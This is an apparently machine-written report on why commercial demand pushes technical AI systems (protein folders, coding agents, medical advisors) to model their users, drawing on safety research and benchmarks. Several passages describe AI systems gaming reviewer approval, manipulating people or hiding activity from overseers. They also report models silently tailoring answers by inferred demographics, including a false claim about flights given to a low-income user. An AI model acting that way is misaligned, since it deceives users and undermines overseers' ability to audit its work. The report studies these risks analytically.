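# Commercial and user pressure to give technical AI systems human-facing abilities

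## Technical AI systems and models of their users

Technical AI systems solve problems in fields such as structural biology, mathematics and software engineering. Some accept problems and return answers in fixed formats, and hold no information about the person who submitted the problem. Others let users say what they want in ordinary language, then infer what they probably meant, do the work and explain the result. Some AI safety researchers have proposed that very capable systems for science and engineering should contain as little information about people as possible. Commercial demand can discourage that design, because a product that anticipates what its users want is usually easier to use.

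A *narrow system* is an AI system for a single technical domain, such as protein structure, theorem proving or code completion. A *human model* is any representation inside a system that predicts human behaviour, beliefs, preferences or approval. A *user model* is a human model of the person, or kind of person, using the system.

Human models and user models need separate names because a chatbot can have the first without the second. A chatbot's core is a large language model, a neural network that learns to continue text. People wrote the text, and it is full of regularities about people, so the network very probably acquires some sort of human model. But *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) points out that developers pretrain these networks on general-purpose data, so they lack information about any specific user's tastes and expectations. Modelling the user takes further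 material. *Promptile* (2026), a paper on reusing people's prompting habits, lists profiles, interaction histories, the user's own writing and traces of behaviour. As examples of what systems can infer about a person, *Towards a unified user modeling language for engineering human centered AI systems* (2025) mentions software that estimates fatigue from smartwatch data and language models that predict attitudes from an interview.

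### Folding a protein with and without a user model

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, takes a protein's amino acid sequence and aligns it with similar sequences from other organisms. It then uses the evolutionary relationships among them to predict the structure, according to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*. This procedure uses no information about the biologist who wanted the prediction, and a laboratory can check the result against an experimentally determined structure without consulting her.

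When a scientist asks whether her inhibitor will still fit if a particular residue mutates, the system has to work out which protein and inhibitor she means, whether she wants an image or a judgment, and how much biochemistry it can leave unexplained. *Speak to a Protein* (Navarro, Torrens-Fontanals and colleagues, 2025) describes a product of roughly this kind, a chat panel beside a 3D molecular viewer. When a user asks to highlight a binding site, a language model writes code that changes the view. Each message also carries the viewer's current state, including the atoms the user has selected and a mark on any object she has edited by hand. The designers had in mind a scientist who knows the target's biology but may not write code, while the software itself holds only the state of the scene and a running summary of the conversation, which it rewrites as the session grows.

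Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, built protein folding into a chat model. The user includes the protein's sequence in an ordinary chat message. If she asks for a structure, the language model emits a special marker that triggers a pretrained structure generator, which receives information about the protein only through the language model's internal states. The system has to infer only one thing about its user, whether she wants a structure or an answer in words. Four ways of phrasing the request triggered folding for every sequence in the test, a fifth did so for 95.5 to 98.2 per cent, and a question that called for text triggered it for at most 1.4 per cent.

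Adding the chat model has so far made structure prediction more convenient but not more accurate. On three benchmark sets, the chat version reached mean TM-scores (agreement with the true structure, where 1 is a perfect match) of 0.808, 0.635 and 0.900, while a direct pipeline without the chat model reached 0.822, 0.682 and 0.917. The two systems were also trained differently, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the chat model. Training the language model on proteins also lowered its score on a sample of general-knowledge questions from 77.4 to 70.3 per cent. Liu and colleagues hope that reasoning in language will eventually improve the predicted structures, but they have not tested this.

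### Kumar and Garrabrant's case for caution

*Thoughts on Human Models*, published in 2019 by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, makes the best-known argument for leaving models of people out of AI systems. Kumar was a research scientist at DeepMind, and Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with broad ability at roughly human level or above. It addresses the safety research of the time, most of which relied on the system learning what people want from their statements, behaviour or approval.

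They first distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they have got it, such as approval or a quick look at whether something seems right. Human models capture the procedures. For example, an accurate predictor of whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome is a model of approval. A system that optimises hard for predicted approval runs into Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops tracking what it measured once it becomes a target.

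The main example is the design of a mass transit system for a new city. The planners run an AGI in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, first on invented city data and then on stranger data to test how it handles unfamiliar cases. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and metrics. The planners must then decide whether to feed in the real city's data and build the resulting design.

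Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether reviewers can trust a transit design that looks good to them depends heavily on whether the AI system that produced it models people. If it does not, the design probably looks good because it is good, since the system had no information about reviewers to exploit. If it does, the design may be tailored to both good transit and the reviewers' approval. Where these differ, the reviewers are badly placed to notice, because they are relying on the same judgement the design may be tailored to satisfy.

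Suppose, for illustration, that half of all candidate designs are good and that reviewers pass 90 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. The share of good designs among those that pass is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82 per cent. If the system learns what reviewers like, so that 80 per cent of its bad designs pass, the share falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53 per cent. Approval is now nearly worthless as evidence, although the reviewers are as careful as before. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of *independent audits*. In information theory terms, the reviewers' judgement is weaker evidence because the mutual information between it and the system's outputs (how much one reveals about the other) has increased. The danger is greatest where it is easier to produce a bad design that looks good than a good one.

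A system without a human model can still end up with flaws that its reviewers miss. When reviewers reject a flawed design, engineers debug the system and run it again, and over many rounds this favours versions whose flaws go unnoticed. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation. They consider it weaker than the pressure inside a system that searches for outputs people will approve, because that search encounters the reviewers' preferences far more often. They illustrate the difference with a student who studies past tests instead of the material, and whose marks become a less reliable measure of their knowledge as they rise.

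Their other main concern is what happens if the builders make a mistake. A good psychological model of the people involved makes it easier for a system to hide activity from overseers, get past security and manipulate people. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," they write, meaning that a small change to a system that models people could turn it into one that manipulates them. Errors in the goal also do more damage when the goal refers to people. A flipped sign would be a nuisance in an objective about solving puzzles but could be catastrophic in one about human preferences. Their more speculative worries include the possibility that a detailed enough simulation of a person could suffer.

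The essay reports no experiments, and Kumar and Garrabrant say they do not mean its arguments to be decisive. It is debatable how far arguments about AGI apply to a chat window on a protein viewer. The audit argument seems the most applicable, since it doesn't require superhuman ability, only a system selected for approval and a user whose approval is the main test of the work. It is much weaker where the work can be checked independently of the user, such as against an experimental structure or with a proof checker.

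### The difficulties they concede

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that their preferred design, a system without human models, is hard to put to use. Even if such a system mastered theorem proving or manufacturing with atomic precision, someone would still have to use that ability to bring about a better future. Giving people a very powerful tool that encodes none of their values would not obviously achieve that.

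Tasks that seem unrelated to people also contain information about them. A transit system is for people, so stating a transit problem properly involves facts about them. Kumar and Garrabrant think that abstract puzzles contain traces of whoever set them, and more so if the puzzle encodes a practical human problem.

The most important commercial difficulty is writing a *specification*, a statement of a task exact enough that someone can check a result without asking the person who wanted it. A protein sequence with a request for its structure comes close to being one, but most requests do not. Explicit objectives tend to leave out things that people care about, so researchers have moved towards indirect instructions that let the machine work out the details. Kumar and Garrabrant could not see how to automate the step from a vague task to a correct specification without modelling people. In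 their scheme, either humans or systems that do not model humans do that work. A customer who wants to type one sentence and get a result is asking for neither. Kumar and Garrabrant also grant that a system without human models may perform worse at some tasks.

They conclude that designers should decide early whether to model humans. It is important to do this very well if it is a good idea, and best not to do it at all otherwise. Developers of commercial products seldom face such a clear choice, because they can add to a product's model of the user one feature at a time.

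### STEM AI and the question of who would want it

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) turned the idea into a concrete proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which let researchers inspect a network's internal workings, to make sure that the model is not reasoning about anything outside those problems. Such a system might become very powerful at technical work and still be far less able to trick people than a system with detailed models of them.

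Hubinger does not claim this makes the system safe. He thinks the most capable STEM AIs would, in the limit, probably develop aims at odds with humans, and he relies on the training and inspection to prevent that in practice. A model that considers only its sandbox could also create further models that consider the world outside it.

He judges each of his eleven proposals on competitiveness as well as safety. *Training competitiveness* is whether a team with a reasonable lead could build AI this way without losing its lead. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system would fill the economic niches that people want AGI to fill. He calls performance competitiveness "perhaps one of the biggest sticking points" for STEM AI, because confining the system to technical problems could massively limit its uses. A company that wants help with contracts, staff or customers would need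 a different system.

He replies that solving purely technical problems, such as protein folding and nanotechnology, might still be enormously profitable, and he thinks the gains could easily surpass those from any other form of advanced AI. If the reason for building advanced AI is to cure major illnesses, a system that does only that may be an acceptable substitute. He adds that STEM AI could not help researchers align later systems, since its safety comes from not thinking about people, and that it might speed up the arrival of those systems.

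AlphaFold's history supports part of the reply, since it shows that a narrow system with no user model can attract many users. Exame's *Corrida entre DeepMind, Anthropic e Meta vai além dos chatbots* (2026) reports that by July 2026 AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million structures and earned its creators the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and that DeepMind counted over 2 million researchers in 190 countries with access to it. It is less clear whether a company will keep working on such a system. KultureGeek's *Google DeepMind démantèle l'équipe AlphaFold pour accélérer sur Gemini* reports that DeepMind has dispersed the AlphaFold team and that several of its scientists now work on projects based on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, though the database stays open. This account is brief and comes from a minor outlet. Scientific prestige and free downloads are also a poor guide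 to revenue, which Hubinger's argument depends on.

Later proposals in the same spirit have mostly restricted things other than what a system may learn about people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a system that estimates probabilities and pursues no goals of its own. It gives up agency but still has to take people into account, because it must distinguish between a statement being true and somebody, who may be lying or mistaken, having made it. *AI and World Models* (2026) suggests an "Engineer AI" that can only create engineering devices such as computer programs, each with a theory of how the device works and safety proofs that ordinary software can check. This is closer to STEM AI, although it restricts what the system produces.

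### How much a system holds about its user

The phrase "models its user" is applied to systems that hold very different amounts of information about the user. The five-step scale below, which is original to this report, distinguishes these amounts.

| Step | What the system holds about the user | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No user data | Nothing | AlphaFold turns a sequence into a structure |
| 2. Statistics of user behaviour | Pooled records of what many users do, keep or reject | Navarro and colleagues drew 50 test questions from recurring patterns of use |
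| 3. Inference of intent within a session | A guess at what this user wants now | The protein viewer's chat receives the user's current selection with each message |
| 4. A lasting profile | Facts and preferences that persist between sessions | Software that observes everyday computer use and builds a general picture of the person, which *Promptile* describes |
| 5. Reasoning about beliefs and feelings | An estimate of what the user thinks, knows or feels | A fatigue estimate from a smartwatch |

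The steps rank systems by how much they hold about an individual, which does not quite match how dangerous they are. Kumar and Garrabrant's example of a human model, a predictor of yes-or-no approval, can sit at step 2 because it needs no information about any one person, yet it is exactly the kind of model that undermines an audit. A lasting profile that records only a preferred file format belongs at step 4 but seems harmless by comparison. The scale also leaves out what a network has learned from its training text. Calpha infers very little about its user, but its language model has learned from a great deal of human writing, while AlphaFold's design uses none.

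### Three routes by which pressure acts

Often a designer simply adds a feature. Navarro and colleagues built their chat on top of a web platform that had already attracted more than 21,000 registered users without it. Since the chat opened in October 2025, 1,921 of those users, about 9 per cent, have tried it. Many of the others may have left long ago, so the figure is weak evidence of how strongly users wanted the feature. Pressure of this kind is at least easy to see, because someone decided to add the feature, and that decision could be reversed.

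Training a system on human approval can also give it a model of its users that no developer intended, because training tends to strengthen any internal representation that helps predict approval. Hubinger warns that a model trained this way might game the approval signal with ideas that sound convincing but turn out to be bad. A user model of this kind is stored in the network's weights, so it is much harder to find than a chat panel, and removing a product feature would leave it in place.

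Finally, buyers may choose a product that has a user model over one that does not. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* argues that specialised biology models take substantial expertise to use and accept only particular kinds of input, whereas a researcher can redirect a general model by changing the prompt. This is a seller's account of its own product, and OpenAI concedes that predicting a complete protein structure remained a clear weakness. But a general product can win customers without beating a specialised one at its own task. Buntz (2026), in *As OpenAI releases GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, tried a plugin that connects AlphaFold to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (a language-model system that writes, runs and tests code over many steps). In about 11 minutes, Codex built him an interactive viewer that fetches any protein's predicted structure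 from AlphaFold's public service. AlphaFold's developers did not have to add anything for this to happen, and users who prefer to ask in plain language can now reach their system through another company's conversational product.

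## Plain-language requests and the inference of what the user wants

A formal input language gives each valid input exactly one meaning. Programming languages work this way, and so does the sequence format that AlphaFold accepts. If a biologist pastes in the wrong protein sequence, AlphaFold predicts that protein's structure anyway. She alone is responsible for specifying what she wants, so the system has no use for information about her.

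When users make requests in plain language, the system has to do part of that work. Suppose an engineer has a program that solves equations numerically, and she types "make the solver faster" to a coding agent. Her request leaves unclear whether she wants exactly the same answers in less time or would accept rougher ones. If she wants the same answers, the agent should rewrite the slow parts of the code, but if rougher ones are acceptable, it only has to loosen the tolerance, the error at which the program stops refining its answer.

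Bayes' rule describes the inference the agent has to make. Write s for a candidate specification, u for the utterance and h for what the system knows about the user, such as her earlier requests. Then

P(s | u, h) ∝ P(u | s, h) P(s | h)

The left side is the probability that she wants s, given her words and her history. The first factor on the right is how likely she would be to choose those words if she did want s. The second is how likely she was to want s before she typed anything. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the system multiplies the two factors for each candidate and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

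With a formal language, the first factor is zero for every specification except the one the input encodes (leaving typing errors aside), and h makes no difference to the answer. With plain language, several specifications remain possible, and h affects both factors. Suppose three in four of the engineer's past requests for speed were for identical answers. The odds that she wants identical answers are then 3 to 1 before she types. Suppose also that she uses a bare phrase like "make the solver faster" 60 per cent of the time when she wants identical answers, but only 20 per cent of the time when rough ones would do, because she usually says when they will. Her wording then multiplies the odds by 3, to 9 to 1, so the agent can be 90 per cent sure that she wants identical answers.

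### Guessing or asking

Whether 90 per cent is good enough depends on how much trouble a mistake causes. Suppose a wrong guess causes the engineer 10 units of lost time and annoyance, and a clarifying question causes 2. If the system has no information about her and assigns the two readings equal probability, guessing has an expected loss of 0.5 × 10 = 5, so it should ask. If her history makes one reading 90 per cent likely, the expected loss falls to 0.1 × 10 = 1, so it should guess. The user model is commercially valuable because it lets the product interrupt her less than a rival that has no information about her, while usually still doing what she wanted. Sometimes the history contains a preference that the request leaves out. In an example from *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a user asks for a web scraper, and only her past sessions show which Python library she likes.

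In general, the system should guess when its chance of being wrong is below the loss from asking a question divided by the loss from a mistake, a ratio of 0.2 here. A system that can ask never has to lose more than 2 on a request, so a user model can save at most 2, even with perfect knowledge of the engineer. The history in the example saves 1. Anything that reduces the loss from asking also reduces the most a user model can save.

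The ceiling holds only if the system detects that a request is ambiguous. A system that always guesses loses 5 without the history and 1 with it, so the user model saves 4. If this simple picture is right, the pressure to model users should be strongest in products that are bad at asking users what they mean.

The example also gives every mistake the same penalty, which is unrealistic in technical work. Suppose the engineer's past requests suggested that she wanted rough answers, but this time she needed exact ones for a safety calculation. A wrong guess might then carry a penalty of 100, so a 10 per cent chance of one would carry an average penalty of 10. The system should ask her even though its guess is probably right.

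### From plan recognition to InstructGPT

Programs that infer what a user is trying to do are much older than language models. MACSYMA, a computer algebra program begun at MIT in the late 1960s, manipulated formulas in response to typed commands. In the late 1970s, Michael Genesereth built a separate program, called an advisor, to help MACSYMA users who got stuck. The advisor inferred a user's plan from the commands she had typed, meaning her goal and the steps she presumably thought would reach it. Sometimes the plan made sense only if she believed something false about a command, such as that the command for extracting a coefficient would work on an expression she had not multiplied out. The advisor then had a likely misconception to correct. It needed a model of the user to explain where she had gone wrong, although MACSYMA could do algebra without one.

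The advisor depended on knowledge about one program and its users. With language models, developers could instead train a general system to follow users' intentions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made the user's intention an explicit training target for OpenAI's commercial models. They started from GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of web text, and noted that this objective differs from following a user's instructions.

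Their method had three stages. First, about 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, most of which they had also written, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those responses. The contractors then ranked several responses to each prompt, with most prompts now coming from OpenAI's customers, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. The reward model scores each response, and the difference between two scores represents the log odds that a contractor would prefer one to the other. Finally, the researchers trained the language model to produce high-scoring responses. They called the result InstructGPT, and OpenAI later used a similar method for ChatGPT.

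The contractors chose the largest InstructGPT model over GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. At least for the prompts these customers sent, training on intent increased a model's appeal to the contractors more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

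The researchers also trained versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions attached. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to these versions 78 and 79 per cent of the time respectively. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that public collections favour tasks a program can mark, such as classification and question answering. Those made up only about 18 per cent of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. Most requests were for tasks without a specification, which could be judged only by whether somebody liked the result. These were general language requests, so we cannot infer from them what share of requests to a technical product would be similar.

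It is less clear whose intentions InstructGPT learned. Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors to infer as best they could what each prompt's writer wanted, and to skip prompts where this was very unclear. The researchers acknowledge that the contractors might differ from the customers. Contractors agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. The reward model also receives only the prompt and the response, so it has no input for the formula's h. InstructGPT learned what hired readers thought people who type such a prompt usually want. That places it at step 2 of the scale in the previous section, pooled statistics. Its reward model is very close to Kumar and Garrabrant's example of a human model, a predictor of approval.

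### What vague requests cost a coding agent

In software engineering, it is easier to measure whether an agent did what the user wanted, because tests can check its code. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problem reports, called issues, from 12 Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Human reviewers have checked that each issue contains enough information to solve the problem. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that other papers call Ambiguous SWE-bench, made these issues vague and measured the effect on six language models working as coding agents.

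The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarise each issue so that a reader would grasp the general problem but a coding agent could not solve it from the summary. On average, the summaries kept about 9 per cent of the names and other specific entities in the original. Each agent then worked under three conditions: with the full issue, with only the summary, and with the summary plus an instruction to question a simulated user. GPT-4o also played the user, and was supposed to answer only from the full issue, developers' comments and the locations of the files to change.

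All six agents did significantly better when they could ask questions than with the summary alone, and significantly better still with the full issue. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of its full-issue score, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 up to 80 per cent, Deepseek-v2 59 per cent and Llama 3.1 70B 54 per cent. Asking questions improved scores over the summary alone by up to 74 per cent. Together, these ratios imply that having only the summary lowered Claude Sonnet 3.5's score by at least a fifth and at most a little over half, compared with the full issue. For Claude Sonnet 4, the loss was between about a tenth and a half.

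Real users are probably not quite this unhelpful. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their summaries with real issues that reviewers had independently judged too vague, and found that the real issues contained more code snippets, error messages and steps for reproducing the fault. Some were just as bare, though. One was essentially a request to implement text printing for a certain kind of mathematical function. The simulated user also differs from a real one in ways that make the agents look better. It answers promptly and knows which files need changing, and the researchers say it may be more cooperative than real users.

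The agents recovered this performance by asking questions, without any history of the person who had reported the issue. However, the researchers had instructed them to ask, and without an instruction the models almost never did. In a second experiment, the researchers gave agents either a full issue or a summary and let them decide whether to ask, using prompts that encouraged questions to different degrees. An ideal agent would have zeros in every column of this table.

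| Model | Failed to ask about a vague issue, neutral prompt | Failed to ask about a vague issue, strongest encouragement | Asked about a complete issue, strongest encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% |

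Encouragement to ask questions made Llama ask about nearly everything and had no effect on Qwen 3 Coder. Only the two Sonnet models distinguished vague issues from complete ones well, even though the two kinds looked very different. In terms of the solver example, most of these agents were guessing at even odds without detecting it, which is when a user model is most useful.

All six models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer agents may do considerably better, but researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *ClarEval* (2026) introduces a benchmark that rewrites clear coding problems so that, for example, the user supplies some data but forgets to say what to do with it. It scores agents partly on how efficiently they find out what the user wants. *Asking What Matters* (2026) proposes a way to train models to ask better questions about software tasks, partly to reduce the burden on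 users.

### User models that nobody specified

So far the user model has been something a developer adds, but a language model might also form one by itself, since the formula rewards it for doing so. Writers' ages, education and tastes affect what they write next, so estimating them can help a network predict text. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant judged that a system trained on human text and video was much more likely to develop human models "by default" than one trained in a computer-generated virtual world.

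Researchers look for such models with probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. If a probe can predict a user's age group from the activations, they contain that information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers alter the activations and see whether the answers change.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to identify a user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model. They used language models to write thousands of conversations in which the user had a particular age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. After each conversation, they added the words "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute,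 and trained the probes on the activations at that point. On conversations not used in training, the probes' best accuracies were between 94 and 98 per cent. Because the added words prompt the model to estimate the attribute, the result shows that it can infer these attributes, but not whether it does so unprompted.

Artificial conversations may also make the task too easy. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on prompts that began with an explicit cue about the user. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts, on a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, but between 0.39 and 0.43 on real conversations. Probes trained on real conversations scored around 0.7 there. In those conversations, the probes had to predict the model's own answer to a multiple-choice question about the user, because the researchers wanted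 to know what the model believed, whether or not it was correct.

Chen and colleagues tested their probes on 19 people, displaying the readings on a dashboard beside the chat while participants asked for advice on clothes, travel and exercise. After six turns, the readings matched participants' reported age, gender and education 78 per cent of the time on average. A program that labelled every participant a college-educated adult woman would have scored about 82 per cent or more, because all 19 had a college degree, at least 17 were adults under 35, and 11 were women. The readings did improve as conversations went on, so the probes were detecting some information about participants, but the study cannot show how well they identify individuals' traits.

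The evidence that models use such information is stronger. Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes, without the added sentence, at the point where the model was about to answer. These were slightly worse than the first set at reading the attributes but better at changing the answers. The researchers used them to shift the activations towards one attribute or its opposite while the model answered 30 questions per attribute, then asked GPT-4 which answer suited which kind of user. GPT-4 matched them correctly at least 93 per cent of the time. When the researchers set a user's socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot claimed there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before.

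More recent work studies cues that users mention in passing. For *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote pairs of conversations on the same topics, each ending with a request for five films. One conversation in each pair contained hints associated with a race, gender or age group, such as a food or a holiday, but never named the group. Across five models, hints associated with Black users and with children reliably changed the recommendations, while hints associated with white users never changed them significantly. Where the effects were strong, the more a hint changed the activations in certain layers, the more it changed the films, with correlations of up to 0.87. On one model, suppressing the direction associated with race reduced the share of race-associated films by about 9 to 13 percentage points, while suppressing a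 random direction had almost no effect.

The models may have done this without inferring who the user was. If someone mentions a Kwanzaa celebration, a model may suggest films on related themes because it is continuing the topic. Yan and colleagues say that their design cannot separate the two explanations. Holmov and colleagues come closer to isolating a user model. They compressed the activations into 128 numbers, chosen so that a copy of the model that had not seen the conversation could use them to reproduce the original's answers about the user. Editing these numbers in Llama-3.1-8B changed the model's answer about the targeted attribute 78 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for a similar edit to the raw activations and 13 per cent for a random one. Editing the user's apparent intent also affected which requests the model refused.

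The edit was not very precise, since it also changed answers about untargeted attributes 37 per cent of the time. Holmov and colleagues estimate that only about a fifth of the compressed representation was specific to the user. They describe the rest, which was the same for everybody, as a default user who is male, European, middle-income and well-meaning.

All these experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. For larger models, Holmov and colleagues cite a 2026 study from the research organisation Transluce, which found that frontier models change their behaviour according to who they infer the user to be and rarely mention it. A bigger limitation here is that the experiments tested attributes such as age and income, which would hardly help an agent decide whether the engineer wants exact answers. None of these studies tested whether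 a model tracks what a user wants from code, the kind of user model that the commercial argument predicts.

### Meeting the demand with less

One way for a developer to support plain-language requests without much user modelling is to restrict the domain, so that each request has few plausible readings. Calpha, the protein chat model from the previous section, has only two readings to choose between.

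An agent can also infer what the user wants from the work instead of from the person. If the engineer's project contains a test that checks the solver's output to twelve decimal places, she probably does not want rough answers, whatever she has asked for before. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' experiment, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked only about what they could not find there. Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per issue and Qwen 3 Coder about six, yet by one measure their questions yielded nearly the same amount of information. Exploring takes computing time but no effort from the user. It does not save work overall, since Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 75 steps when it could ask questions and 65 when it could not.

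Asking clarifying questions is the most direct substitute for a user model. The answer settles the request and, unlike an inference the system never mentions, leaves a record that a reviewer can later compare with the result. Good questions require some idea of the person who will answer them. Deepseek-v2 often asked about implementation details that the simulated user did not know, while the Claude models asked how the program misbehaved, which a person reporting a fault can usually say. But an agent can know what people who report faults can generally answer without keeping anything about a particular user.

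Users can also state their preferences once, for instance in a settings file that tells the agent never to trade accuracy for speed. This creates a lasting profile, but the user wrote it and can read or delete it. A language model may not confine itself to such a profile, even when told to. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised language models affect people over time, gave models facts that participants had stated and told the models not to speculate about anything else. It did not examine the effects of inferred attributes, which it describes as an important gap. Yan and colleagues found that telling small models to ignore demographics often had little effect, and sometimes moved one model's recommendations further towards the stereotype.

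Forms go further, because they present their questions before the user has typed anything. If the solver had a field for the tolerance, "faster" would have only one remaining meaning. The designers of a form need to know what people usually want in order to choose the fields and default values, but the system itself need not contain that knowledge. However, every user has to deal with every field, and the form cannot accept a request that the designers did not foresee.

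In their review of earlier work, Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe an intermediate option for software. The system turns a plain-language request into test cases, which the user approves or corrects before the system writes any code. The approved tests are at least a partial specification, and anybody can run them. The drawback is that this again requires effort from users, who have to read specifications even though they came to the product to avoid writing them.

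A formal language removes the ambiguity for people willing to learn it. A mathematician who states a theorem in the language of a proof checker has fixed what will count as a proof, and the system that searches for one needs no information about her. If she describes the theorem in English instead, another system has to translate it, and that system has to infer what she wants, as the coding agent does. She can still read the formal statement and reject it before the search begins, if she knows the language well enough to spot a mistake.

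## Explanations fitted to the person who receives them

Users often want to know why they should believe an answer. A system also needs a user model to explain its answers, because an explanation that suits a specialist may mean nothing to a beginner. Developers of medical software faced this problem in the 1970s.

### MYCIN and what physicians wanted from it

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, advised physicians on serious infections such as meningitis. It used about 450 if-then rules that the researchers had worked out with physicians. Under one rule, if a patient has bacterial meningitis and serious burns, and the stained culture showed no organisms, then the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* may be responsible, with a certainty of 0.5. MYCIN worked backwards from the conclusion it needed, looking for rules that could establish it and prompting the physician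 for missing facts.

This design made simple explanations easy to produce. A physician could ask why the program needed a fact or how it had reached a conclusion, and it would display the rule involved. But Clancey (1979) notes in *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* that MYCIN had no model of the user, so it never adjusted an explanation to her competence or interests.

In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) surveyed 146 physicians to find out what would make such programs acceptable. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing, and 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated physicians practising nearby. The physicians rated 15 possible requirements from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain diagnostic and treatment decisions scored highest, at 1.42, ahead of being available at any time and place, at 1.14. Never making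 an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45.

Physicians may have given infallibility a low score just because they considered it unrealistic, since they don't expect it of human colleagues either. Teach and Shortliffe conclude that physicians would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate it was. The survey can't establish that, because it recorded opinions about mostly imaginary programs rather than decisions to use one. The sample also came from a single area, and only 41 per cent of the physicians outside the course returned the questionnaire.

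The physicians wanted explanations, but nobody had asked them whether a program should fit its explanations to the reader. Teach and Shortliffe added that recommendation themselves, calling for explanations in terms that were "understandable and persuasive" to users and preferably adapted to their background knowledge. By Kumar and Garrabrant's audit argument, a physician who understands the reasoning is better able to catch a mistake, but one who is merely persuaded by the explanation is less able to catch it than if she had received none.

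### Where the user model entered

MYCIN's rules often left out the reason for a recommendation. For one infection, the program listed certain pairs of drugs as its first choice without mentioning that the drugs in each pair reinforce each other. An expert would know this, but a student might not. Wallis and Shortliffe (1982), in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, built a prototype that could give experts and students different explanations.

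The user rates her expertise from 1 to 10. The builders of the knowledge base score every concept for complexity and importance. The program mentions a concept if its complexity is between the user's expertise and 2 points above it, or if its importance is at least 2 points above her expertise. It always includes the first and last concepts in the causal chain. The table applies these rules to the example of how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones.

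| Concept, from cause to effect | Complexity | Importance | Expertise 3 | Expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid gland | 3 | 8 | Shown | Shown |
| Raised cyclic AMP (a signalling molecule) | 9 | 1 | – | – |
| More active bone-dissolving cells | 8 | 1 | – | Shown |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | – | Shown |
| High blood calcium | 3 | 8 | Shown | Shown |
| High urinary calcium | 7 | 4 | – | Shown |
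| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | – | – |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | Shown | Shown |

The less expert user learns that the gland raises blood calcium, which causes stones. The more expert user gets the mechanism in between. High blood calcium is too simple for her range of 6 to 8, and the prototype includes it only because it is important. The user model is tiny, and she supplies it herself. Wallis and Shortliffe also sketched a more ambitious version that would estimate her knowledge of each part of the subject from her questions and correct that estimate when something she did contradicted it. They report no test of whether users understood more or made better decisions with the prototype.

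Clancey's GUIDON had already gone further a few years before this prototype. It used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. The student played the physician, asking for facts about a patient and proposing which organisms were causing the infection, while GUIDON compared her reasoning with MYCIN's. To do this, it kept what Clancey called an overlay model, which represented the student's knowledge as a subset of MYCIN's. Whenever she had enough facts for one of MYCIN's rules to apply, GUIDON estimated whether she had drawn the same conclusion, taking into account the rule's complexity, her level of training and what she had done earlier.

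GUIDON uses the estimate to choose what to do next. If the student probably doesn't know the relevant rule, it tells her the evidence or asks an easy true-or-false question. If she probably does, it asks a harder question to expose gaps. On the five-step scale from the report's first section, GUIDON keeps a lasting profile of the user (step 4) that includes estimates of what she knows (step 5).

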